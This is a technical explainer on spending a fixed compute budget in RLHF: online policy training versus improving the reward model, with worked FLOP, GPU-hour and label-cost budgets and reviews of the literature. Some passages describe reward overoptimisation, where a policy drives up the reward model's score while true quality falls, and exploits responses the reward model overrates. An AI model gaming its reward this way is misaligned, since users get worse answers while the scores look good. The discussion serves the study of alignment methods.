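# Online RLHF or a Better Reward Model: How to Spend a Fixed Compute Budget on Language Model Alignment

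## How preference training works and what the two options are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare responses two at a time. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI made the method famous with ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on web text.

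RLHF matters most for qualities that no program can check, such as tact, clarity and helpfulness. When a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code, developers can reward the model for being right. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places most of the new work in post-training in this second area. But even DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model known for its use of checkable rewards, went through a last stage of training that combined them with reward models for general preferences. A team working on these harder-to-check qualities has two obvious ways to spend its budget. It can train the language model further against the reward model it already has, or it can develop a better reward model.

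### One prompt through the pipeline

In an example prompt from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. A model trained only on web text continues the text, so it may add three more worried messages instead of replying. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by giving the model example prompts with good responses and training it to predict those responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard, needed roughly 10,000 such examples. The fine-tuned model is called the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

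The team then samples from the policy. Because the policy draws its tokens at random, two runs on the same prompt give two different responses. Suppose one run tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges the stress before suggesting a single quick rehearsal. These two texts are a response pair. An annotator reads both and marks the warmer one as better, which produces one label. The label carries very little information, only which response was preferred, but *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that people find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one accurately. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this stage.

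The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. To get from scores to a prediction about the annotator they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

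Only the difference between the scores counts. A lead of one point predicts that the annotator will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model already puts the warm response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it has the order wrong by one point, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. Note that the loss covers only the pairs in the dataset. The finished reward model will return a score for any text at all, including text quite unlike anything the annotators saw, and no label constrains those scores directly.

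In the last stage the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy's probabilities towards what scored well. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

in which $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting policy. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the first has moved from the second: it is the average, over responses that $\pi$ writes, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model only stands in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score too far reaches overoptimisation, the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

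This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the warm response scores one point higher than the blunt one, its odds against the blunt one grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Nobody can compute the best policy directly, because $Z(x)$, the term that makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible response. Developers approximate the policy with reinforcement learning, mostly using one of two algorithms.

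Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains an extra network, the value function, to predict at each token the reward still to come. It then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO also clips the updates, so once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the intended direction, it gets no further push from the same batch.

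Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, removes PPO's value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but the standard version adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

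A reward model is also useful without policy training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This requires the compute to generate n responses every time someone asks a question.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The exact solution above gives the best policy for a given reward. Solved the other way round, it gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

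$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What is left is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

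Suppose training doubles the probability of the warm response and halves that of the blunt one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the warm response's implied reward is higher by $0.5 \times \log 4$, or about 0.69 points. Used as a reward model, the policy then assigns a 67% probability to the annotator's choice. The loss depends only on this difference in reward, so training can reduce it while making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice.

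Dong and colleagues observe that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum if optimisation is perfect. In practice, they train on different data. DPO is usually trained offline, meaning the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs, which other models may have written, and never from its own responses. The DPO loss does not require this. It can also be applied to new pairs sampled from the policy, with a reward model picking the better response in each pair.

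### Two meanings of "online"

The literature uses "online" for two practices. In the first, the policy generates fresh responses during training and a fixed reward model scores them. In the second, annotators label those fresh responses, and the labels are used to train the reward model further. The second requires annotators as well as compute, so the distinction matters when comparing budgets.

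Two papers from Google DeepMind use "offline" and "online" to mean different things. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the offline method trains the policy on a fixed dataset of response pairs. The online method samples pairs from the current policy and ranks them with a preference model trained once on that same dataset, so it uses no new labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the offline method collects labels on the starting policy's responses, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the policy on its own fresh samples, scored by the finished reward model. Tang and colleagues would call that method online. The later paper's online method collects new labels after every batch of 64 prompts and updates both the reward model and the policy each time.

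| Source and term | Responses that train the policy | New labels during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, "offline" | Fixed dataset | None |
| Tang and colleagues, "online" | Current policy | None |
| Asghari and colleagues, "offline RLHF" | Current policy | None |
| Asghari and colleagues, "periodic RLHF" | Current policy | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), with both models retrained from their starting points |
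| Asghari and colleagues, "online RLHF" | Current policy | Every batch |
| Dong and colleagues, "online iterative RLHF" | Recent policy, in rounds | Every round by definition; in their own runs a ready-made preference model gives the verdicts |

So both DeepMind papers can report that online beats offline while comparing different things. The first varies where the responses come from, while the second keeps that roughly constant and varies whether the reward model learns anything new.

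The theoretical paper *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also uses the second meaning, defining offline RLHF by a fixed log of labels and online RLHF by new labels collected with each round's policy. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts methods by where the responses came from. Learning is on-policy if the current model wrote them and off-policy otherwise. The survey describes this distinction as related to online versus offline but not identical with it. Even "on-policy" is used a little loosely, since it is common to take up to four update steps on one batch of responses, and the policy changes slightly during those steps.

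Online training means training the policy on responses it samples during training, whether or not the reward model changes. It is called iterative training when it proceeds in a few large rounds. A renewed reward model is one that is trained further, usually on new labels, while the policy is training. Many papers test online training without a renewed reward model, which takes fewer resources than doing both.

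### What a better reward model can mean

"Improve the reward model" covers at least four purchases.

- More labels of the same kind. This is the plainest purchase, and the bill grows with every pair.
- Better chosen pairs. Asghari and colleagues sample sixteen responses to a prompt and send the annotator the two on which an ensemble of 100 small reward predictors disagrees most. For a question about the sentiment of a remark, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model nothing, whereas one between "positive" and "Neutral" settles something.
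- A larger model, or a stronger one to start from, fitted to the same labels.
- More computation per verdict. A judge is a reward model that gives its verdict as generated text, and it can write out its reasons before it decides. The scoring model described above reads a response once and returns a number, so a judge that reasons costs more on every comparison.

The design of the reward model also matters. Dong and colleagues trained two versions from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data, one that scores each response separately and one that reads both responses side by side and predicts which is preferred. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the right response, the side-by-side version scored 94.7% and the other 86.4%, though the side-by-side version was about a point worse on ordinary chat. Researchers disagree about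 whether such gains lead to a better policy.

### Gold evaluators and win rates

The usual measure of success is the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers one model's responses to another's. Each win rate applies to only one opponent. Elo ratings put many models on a single scale, as on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous responses in pairs. Elo comes from chess and is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

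Ideally people would do the judging, but almost all the controlled experiments on this question need too many judgments for that to be practical. Tang and colleagues, for example, tested each policy on 2,048 prompts, and they tested policies at many stages of training, under many settings and on four datasets. Researchers therefore use a gold evaluator, a stronger model whose judgments they treat as correct within the experiment. Tang and colleagues trained one with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel all the training pairs. They trained the policy and the ordinary preference model, each with 770 million parameters, on those labels, then used the gold evaluator to judge the results. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, both to supply the labels and to judge a policy with 9 billion parameters.

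Besides being cheaper, a gold evaluator lets researchers measure true quality at every step and see when the reward model's score diverges from it, which would be hard to do with human annotators. But in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the evaluator labels responses using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the simulated annotators fit the reward model's assumptions exactly, and real people may not. Asghari and colleagues argue that the evaluator is far larger than the policy, so its choices should be complex enough for the findings to carry over to people. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

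Win rates from different papers also can't be compared directly, because they are measured against different opponents. Asghari and colleagues measure against the starting policy, so a 50% win rate means that training achieved nothing. Tang and colleagues measure against a policy trained directly on the gold evaluator's verdicts, so 50% would be an excellent result.

### The question and its budgets

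A team has a starting policy, a set of labels, a reward model fitted to those labels, and a fixed budget left to spend. It can spend the budget on online training against that reward model, or it can improve the reward model first and train the policy less. The question is which option produces a final policy that wins more comparisons when its eventual users are the judges.

The answer may depend on whether the fixed budget is compute, human labels or training time. Compute is used to sample responses, score them and update the models. Labels take annotators' time, and Dong and colleagues consider fresh human feedback out of reach for most open-source projects. Training time is a separate limit because renting more chips doesn't shorten the wait when a round of training needs labels from the previous round.

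A method can use less of one resource by using more of another. Neither Asghari and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues held compute fixed when they compared online and offline methods. Asghari and colleagues compared methods by the number of labels used, but their online method sampled sixteen responses per prompt while their offline method sampled two. Tang and colleagues acknowledged that online methods tend to need more compute, but they compared policies at equal KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved and gives little indication of how much compute that took.

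## What each option costs

The standard way to estimate compute is to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. A language model uses each of its parameters about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so reading or writing a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6, because the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, adds another 4. *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) uses this rule to estimate the dollar cost of published training runs. The rule leaves out the extra computation for attention over long texts, so it is more accurate for ordinary chat than for long chains of reasoning.

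### A worked budget

Suppose a team has a policy with 8 billion parameters, a reward model of the same size, 60,000 labelled response pairs, and 60,000 prompts for online training. Prompts and responses are 500 tokens long. The team samples eight responses to each prompt and trains the policy with GRPO, which needs no value function. At this size, a forward pass takes $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 = 1.6 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token, and training takes $4.8 \times 10^{10}$.

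To train the reward model, the team runs it over two texts per pair, each with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token response, for a total of 120 million tokens. In the online pass, the policy processes each prompt once and generates eight responses, for 4,500 tokens per prompt. The reward model and the frozen reference copy, which is used to compute the KL penalty, then each process all 480,000 responses with their prompts. Finally, the policy trains on the responses. The table gives the compute for each step in units of $10^{18}$ FLOPs, first with the 8B reward model and then with a 70B one.

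| Step | Tokens | 8B reward model | 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model | 120 million | 5.8 | 50.4 |
| Generating responses | 270 million | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Scoring them | 480 million | 7.7 | 67.2 |
| Reference model | 480 million | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Updating the policy | 480 million | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Online pass (the four steps above) | | 42.7 | 102.2 |
| Online pass plus reward model training | | 48.5 | 152.6 |

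With the small reward model, one online pass uses about seven times as much compute as training the reward model did, more than half of it to update the policy. PPO would add about 31 units for the forward pass and training of a value function as large as the policy. Offline training with DPO on the same 60,000 pairs uses about 7.7 units, less than a fifth of the online pass. It needs a forward pass of the reference model and a training pass of the policy over 120 million tokens.

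Moving to the 70B reward model makes the online pass 2.4 times as expensive, and scoring becomes its largest item by far. If the team also has to train that reward model, the whole bill is 3.1 times what it was. Training the 70B model once on the 60,000 pairs costs more than the entire online pass did with the 8B one, so a team that wants the larger scorer has strong reason to look for a ready-made one. (How much a larger reward model improves the policy is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

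Other ways of improving the reward model use less compute. Asghari and colleagues choose better pairs by sampling sixteen responses to each prompt instead of two. For 60,000 prompts, this would add 6.7 units of generation, plus the compute needed to score the extra responses. An 8B judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each response before scoring it would add only 3.8 units to the online pass, or 9%. But it would also double the number of tokens to wait for, and this delay turns out to be a bigger drawback than the added compute.

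### Why generation takes most of the time

Generation accounts for a tenth of the FLOPs in the online pass but usually takes more time than any other step. *RLHFSpec* (2025) attributes more than 68% of the running time to generation in RLHF with a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour et al. (2026) measured 49% when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on prompt and response lengths from real Azure traffic, and 58% when they lengthened the responses to imitate extended reasoning. Longer responses can raise the share much further. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it was 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, and it passed 95% at 32,000 tokens or more.

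The cause is memory. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip must fetch all the parameters again for each one. An 8B model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, so when generating a single response, the chip moves 16 billion bytes per token to do 16 billion FLOPs, or 1 FLOP per byte. Nvidia's A100 could do about 156 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. In scoring and training, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the parameters.

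Generating many responses in parallel helps because each fetch of the model's weights is then used for all of them. But responses differ in length, so the batch shrinks as the short ones finish. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports timings for one batch from Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the responses finished within 10 seconds, 90% within 16 and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123. The hardware spent three quarters of that time on the last 1% of the responses. In the ordinary synchronous set-up, training can't start until the last response finishes.

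Engineers can shorten the wait in several ways. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the policy checks them all in one forward pass, which gives the chip more arithmetic to do per fetch. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and whole training steps about 1.4 times as fast, with no visible change in accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends running generation on separate chips while training works on the previous batch, for a speedup of 1.3 to 1.5 times, but the policy then learns from responses by a slightly older version of itself.

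Measuring the worked budget in hours rather than FLOPs changes the comparison. Sarr estimates from Meta's published figures for Llama 2 that each chip sustained about 136 trillion FLOPs per second throughout pretraining. At that rate, the scoring, reference and update steps with the 8B reward model take 79 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). If generation takes 70% of the total time, the online pass takes about 262 GPU-hours, three times what its FLOP count suggests. The 70B reward model would add about 122 GPU-hours of scoring, making the pass about 1.5 times as long, though it uses 2.4 times as many FLOPs. FLOP counts therefore understate the time online training takes and overstate the relative increase from using a larger reward model. They also understate the time taken by a judge that reasons in writing, since most of its work is generation too.

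### What human labels cost

Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A preference from an AI model costs less than a cent. Sarr gives a lower range for human labels, $0.30 to $0.67, and the $0.67 figure comes from a 2024 paper. The 60,000 labels in the worked budget would cost $60,000 at Lambert's lowest price, $18,000 at Sarr's lowest, and under $600 from an AI model.

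Compute has become more expensive this year. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites market data showing that renting an Nvidia H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Even at $4.50, the 262 GPU-hours of the online pass cost about $1,180, and training the 8B reward model costs about $50. Both figures are probably too high for an H100, because Sarr's processing rate comes from older chips.

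| Purchase | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| 60,000 human labels at $1 | $60,000 |
| 60,000 AI labels | under $600 |
| Training the 8B reward model once | $50 |
| Training a 70B reward model once | $460 |
| One online pass, 8B reward model | $1,180 |
| One online pass, 70B reward model | $1,730 |

At this scale, a team that pays people for labels gives up few of them by training online. Cancelling the online pass would pay for about 1,200 more labels, which is 2% of the dataset. If the labels come from an AI model, the same money would buy at least 118,000 and triple the dataset, so the team faces a real tradeoff. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but show little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent and carry the labelling model's biases into the whole dataset.

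The comparison also depends on model size and response length. Increasing either raises the cost of an online pass, but the price per labeled pair stays the same unless longer responses take annotators longer to read. If the policy and the reward model each have 70 billion parameters and responses run to 8,000 tokens, one online pass costs about $88,000 on the same assumptions, which is more than the human labels cost at $1 each. The $88,000 figure is still an underestimate, because generation takes more than 70% of the time at such lengths.

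Human labels also take weeks to arrive. Lambert describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, that delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Teams expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because the instructions are still changing, which raises the price per usable label. The responses that annotators compare should come from the current model or a close relative, and labels lose value if a team can't use them promptly. The online pass in the worked budget would take only about a day and a half on eight chips. A method that needs fewer labels, as Asghari and colleagues claim theirs does, could therefore save far more money than the extra sampling costs, but only if annotators can keep up with the training.

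### An experiment with a fixed compute budget

One paper from July 2026 does hold compute roughly fixed while it varies how much goes on the reward. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the bill into search (generating responses), learning (updating the policy) and reward (running the scoring model). They describe each run by its update share:

$$\rho = \frac{C_{\text{learning}}}{C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{learning}} + C_{\text{reward}}}$$

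In the worked budget above, updates make up 54% of the total with the 8B reward model and 23% with the 70B one, counting the reference model.

Wilhelm and Kao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling two responses per problem. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. Larger policies trained for proportionally fewer steps, so a 3B policy got half as many as a 1.5B one. In the experiments most relevant here, they fixed the policy at 3B and planned 135 runs, covering every combination of five rewards, three compute budgets and nine LoRA matrix sizes. Three of the rewards were rules that check the final answer, with or without credit for format and near misses. The fourth was a low-compute imitation of step-by-step feedback, and the fifth was a 7B process reward model, which scores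 each step of a solution.

The runs with the highest training reward had an update share of about 0.72 under the rule-based rewards and about 0.44 under the process reward model. Most of this difference follows from how Wilhelm and Kao count compute, so it is little reason to use less compute on updates when the scorer is large. They count updates at roughly 85% of their usual compute because LoRA trains so few parameters. At the usual 2 FLOPs per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, a policy that trains once on every token it writes uses 5.1 FLOPs per parameter on updates for every 2 on generation. The update share is then $5.1/7.1 \approx 0.72$ before any experiment. Adding a 7B scorer to a 3B policy lowers it to about 0.43. Larger LoRA matrices barely change these numbers. Wilhelm and Kao warn that the lower share is not evidence that process reward models need less learning,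 only that the scorer uses part of the budget.

The choice of evaluation changes which runs look best. On held-out problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, the settings with the most updates usually had the highest accuracy. Wilhelm and Kao also used a separate model to score the quality of the reasoning, and the middle setting scored highest for all three rewards they tested this way. The top reasoning score, 0.780, went to a policy trained on rule-based partial credit, which takes little compute, while the best policy trained with the real process reward model scored 0.761.

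The process reward model had an accuracy of 0.714, against 0.708 for the plain right-or-wrong reward. That is a gap of three problems on a 500-problem test, and chance alone could produce a much larger one. The link between allocation and reward is also weak. Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict a run's reward from its update share in the experiments that varied model size, but predicting the same reward for every run gave smaller errors on average than any of their curves.

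The paper's plainest recommendation, that anyone reporting a compute budget should say how much of it went to each part, still holds. But its results don't settle how to spend a budget when training on human preferences. A team training a model to be tactful can't use a rule that takes almost no compute to run, so it has to spend compute on some kind of reward model, and the paper offers no evidence on how good that model should be.

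### More prompts or more samples per prompt

Within the online pass there is a further decision. The same number of responses can come from many prompts with one sample each, or from fewer prompts with many. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a rule for this. (This is Kenton Tang of Edinburgh, not the Tang of the DeepMind paper.) They bound the gap between the policy's average score on a sample of prompts and its true value over all prompts. With $n$ prompts and $K$ samples per prompt, the part of the bound that comes from sampling is proportional to

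$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

A new prompt shrinks both terms, while another sample for an old prompt shrinks only the second. If every response costs the same, the best choice is therefore $K = 1$. In practice a new prompt costs something extra, because the model has to read it, and further samples can reuse that reading. Call the cost of reading a prompt $c_{\text{read}}$ and the cost of writing one response $c_{\text{write}}$. The bound is then smallest at the following number of samples, or at one sample if the formula gives less than one:

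$$K^* = \left(\frac{c_{\text{read}}}{c_{\text{write}}}\right)^{2/3}$$

In the worked budget the prompt and the response are equally long, so in FLOPs the ratio is 1 and the rule gives one sample per prompt. The rule would give eight only if reading a prompt took about 23 times as much compute as writing a response, which might happen with very long documents and short answers. A refined version multiplies the compute ratio by the variance of scores between responses to the same prompt, divides by the variance between prompts, and takes the square root. If reading and writing took equal compute, eight samples would then require the variance within a prompt to be 64 times the variance between prompts.

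The derivation assumes independent prompts, rewards between 0 and 1, and a cap on how much any single response can add to the KL penalty. More importantly, it concerns how accurately a team can measure its objective from a sample, not how fast the policy learns. GRPO, for example, could not learn at all with $K = 1$, because the reward of the only response in a group always equals the group's average.

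Experiments on learning suggest the opposite. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to train on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. They varied the number of samples per problem from 8 to 2,048. The best number rose with the compute budget and then levelled off, at 512 on the easier problems in one set of runs and lower on the harder ones. Their explanation is that a training update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another, and that more samples per problem spread the gains more evenly. On the easier problems, varying the number of samples per problem changed the final reward by up to 9%, while varying the number of problems per batch changed it by only 2%.

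For a team using GRPO, the experiments are the better guide, although nobody knows whether their numbers hold for a learned reward model. Drawing hundreds of samples per prompt gives the policy many more chances to produce a response that the reward model overrates. This problem rarely arises when a rule checks the answer.

Tang, Chen and He's bound has a separate term for this kind of error. This term is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. Extra prompts or samples don't reduce it. More labels can, especially on responses like those the current policy writes, but Tang, Chen and He don't derive a rule for how many to collect.

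## The case for spending on online training

Training changes the responses a policy generates. Supporters of online training therefore argue that a fixed dataset contains no information about what the policy will generate after a thousand updates, which is what users will read. They conclude that the policy should keep generating responses during training, with a reward model scoring them, and that a team that already has a usable reward model should spend the rest of its budget on sampling.

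### An example with three responses

Suppose there are only three possible responses to the user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. A tells the user to call in sick, B is the warm reply, and C is the blunt one. The starting policy generates A 20% of the time and B and C 40% of the time each. Annotators compared only B with C, and chose B two-thirds of the time.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the DPO loss is lowest when B is four times as likely as C, because B's implied reward must lead by $\log 2$ and $0.5 \times \log 4 = \log 2$. The loss has no term for A, so it can't distinguish between the last three policies in this table:

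| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.693 |
| A unchanged | 20% | 64% | 16% | 0.637 |
| A almost gone | 1% | 79.2% | 19.8% | 0.637 |
| A dominant | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.637 |

Under the last policy, 19 users in 20 get the advice to call in sick. This happens because training makes both labelled responses less likely, C more so than B, as is common in DPO training. The probability that B and C lose shifts to other responses, and the labels don't determine which ones.

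In online training the policy soon writes A itself. If it draws eight samples, there is an 83% chance that at least one is A, and the reward model then scores it. If A scores one point below C, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective writes A about 1% of the time, B 79% and C 20%. Online training therefore determines A's probability, which the offline loss left open. But the result depends on the reward model's score for A, which no annotator compared with anything. If the reward model wrongly put A two points above C, the best policy would write A 85% of the time.

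### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem about coverage, which is how well the labelled responses represent those a policy might give. They assume that the labelled responses come from the starting policy. Global coverage then means that some constant satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{global}}$$

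for every prompt, every response and every possible policy $\pi$. Local coverage asks for the same thing, with a constant $C_{\text{local}}$, only from policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. Write $J$ for the KL-penalised objective with the true human reward in place of the reward model's score, and $\varepsilon$ for the mean squared error of the learned reward on the starting policy's responses. Song and colleagues prove that

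$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) = O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. The proof also uses three responses, A, B and C. Suppose the starting policy never writes A, and DPO's implied rewards for B and C are both too low by 0.05, a tiny fitting error. With $\beta = 0.5$, B and C each get $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of their correct probability. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to A, and the KL divergence becomes infinite because the starting policy gave A no probability.

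A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but the coverage constant is enormous. If each token in a 500-token response has probability one half, the starting policy writes that response with probability $2^{-500}$. A policy that always wrote it would give it about $10^{150}$ times the probability that the starting policy does.

Online training avoids this as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, no response in the exact solution of the objective is more than $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as it was at the start. DPO has no such limit, because its implied reward is a log ratio of probabilities, which can grow without bound.

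The theorem compares worst cases and does not predict how well either method will do. Even with a constant of 55, a typical reward error of 0.1 allows a loss of 5.5 points, which is more than the full two-point width of the scale. DPO can also get unseen responses right. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 features each and labelled pairs from 50 of them. Both DPO and online training raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. When they removed the shared features and treated 500 responses as unrelated, DPO moved probability to unseen responses whether they were good or bad. Language models share features between responses, so offline training generalizes to unseen responses better than the three-response example suggests.

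Song and colleagues also tested a cheap remedy. Their method, HyPO, trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss but computes a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, which nobody has to score. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. So fresh samples helped even without a reward model. However, HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues concede that their theory may not explain everything online training adds. (Tang and colleagues credit on-policy sampling, but the explanation is in dispute.)

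### The first online versions of DPO

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, had already argued that offline methods need data covering the whole space of prompts and responses, which is exponentially large. They proposed iterative DPO, which applies the DPO loss in rounds to new pairs from the latest policy, ranked by a person or an external reward model. The starting policy remains the reference throughout. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained with their methods reached a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. They report that this beat many larger models.

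Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, shortened the cycle to a single step. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, another language model chooses between them, and the policy trains on that pair immediately. The method also works with losses other than DPO's.

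He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, had the AI model score responses instead of picking a winner, to get more information from each judgement. They then used the scores to weight ordinary supervised training on the policy's responses. They report closer agreement with human judgements and better policies than with the method of Guo and colleagues.

### How often the policy needs fresh responses

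If slightly old responses work as well as fresh ones, generation and training don't have to be synchronized at every step. *BPO* (2024) varied how often new preference data was collected while holding the total constant, and recommended keeping the policy close to the version that generated the latest responses.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran the more direct test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only the number of updates before the copy of the model that generates responses received the latest weights. Their offline version also learned from the model's own responses, all generated before training began. The comparison therefore shows how much out-of-date responses hurt performance, separately from the effect of using another model's responses.

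The instruction-following experiments used 1,000 real user prompts and an 8B reward model that stayed fixed. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, and results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The last two measure instruction following, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

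| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
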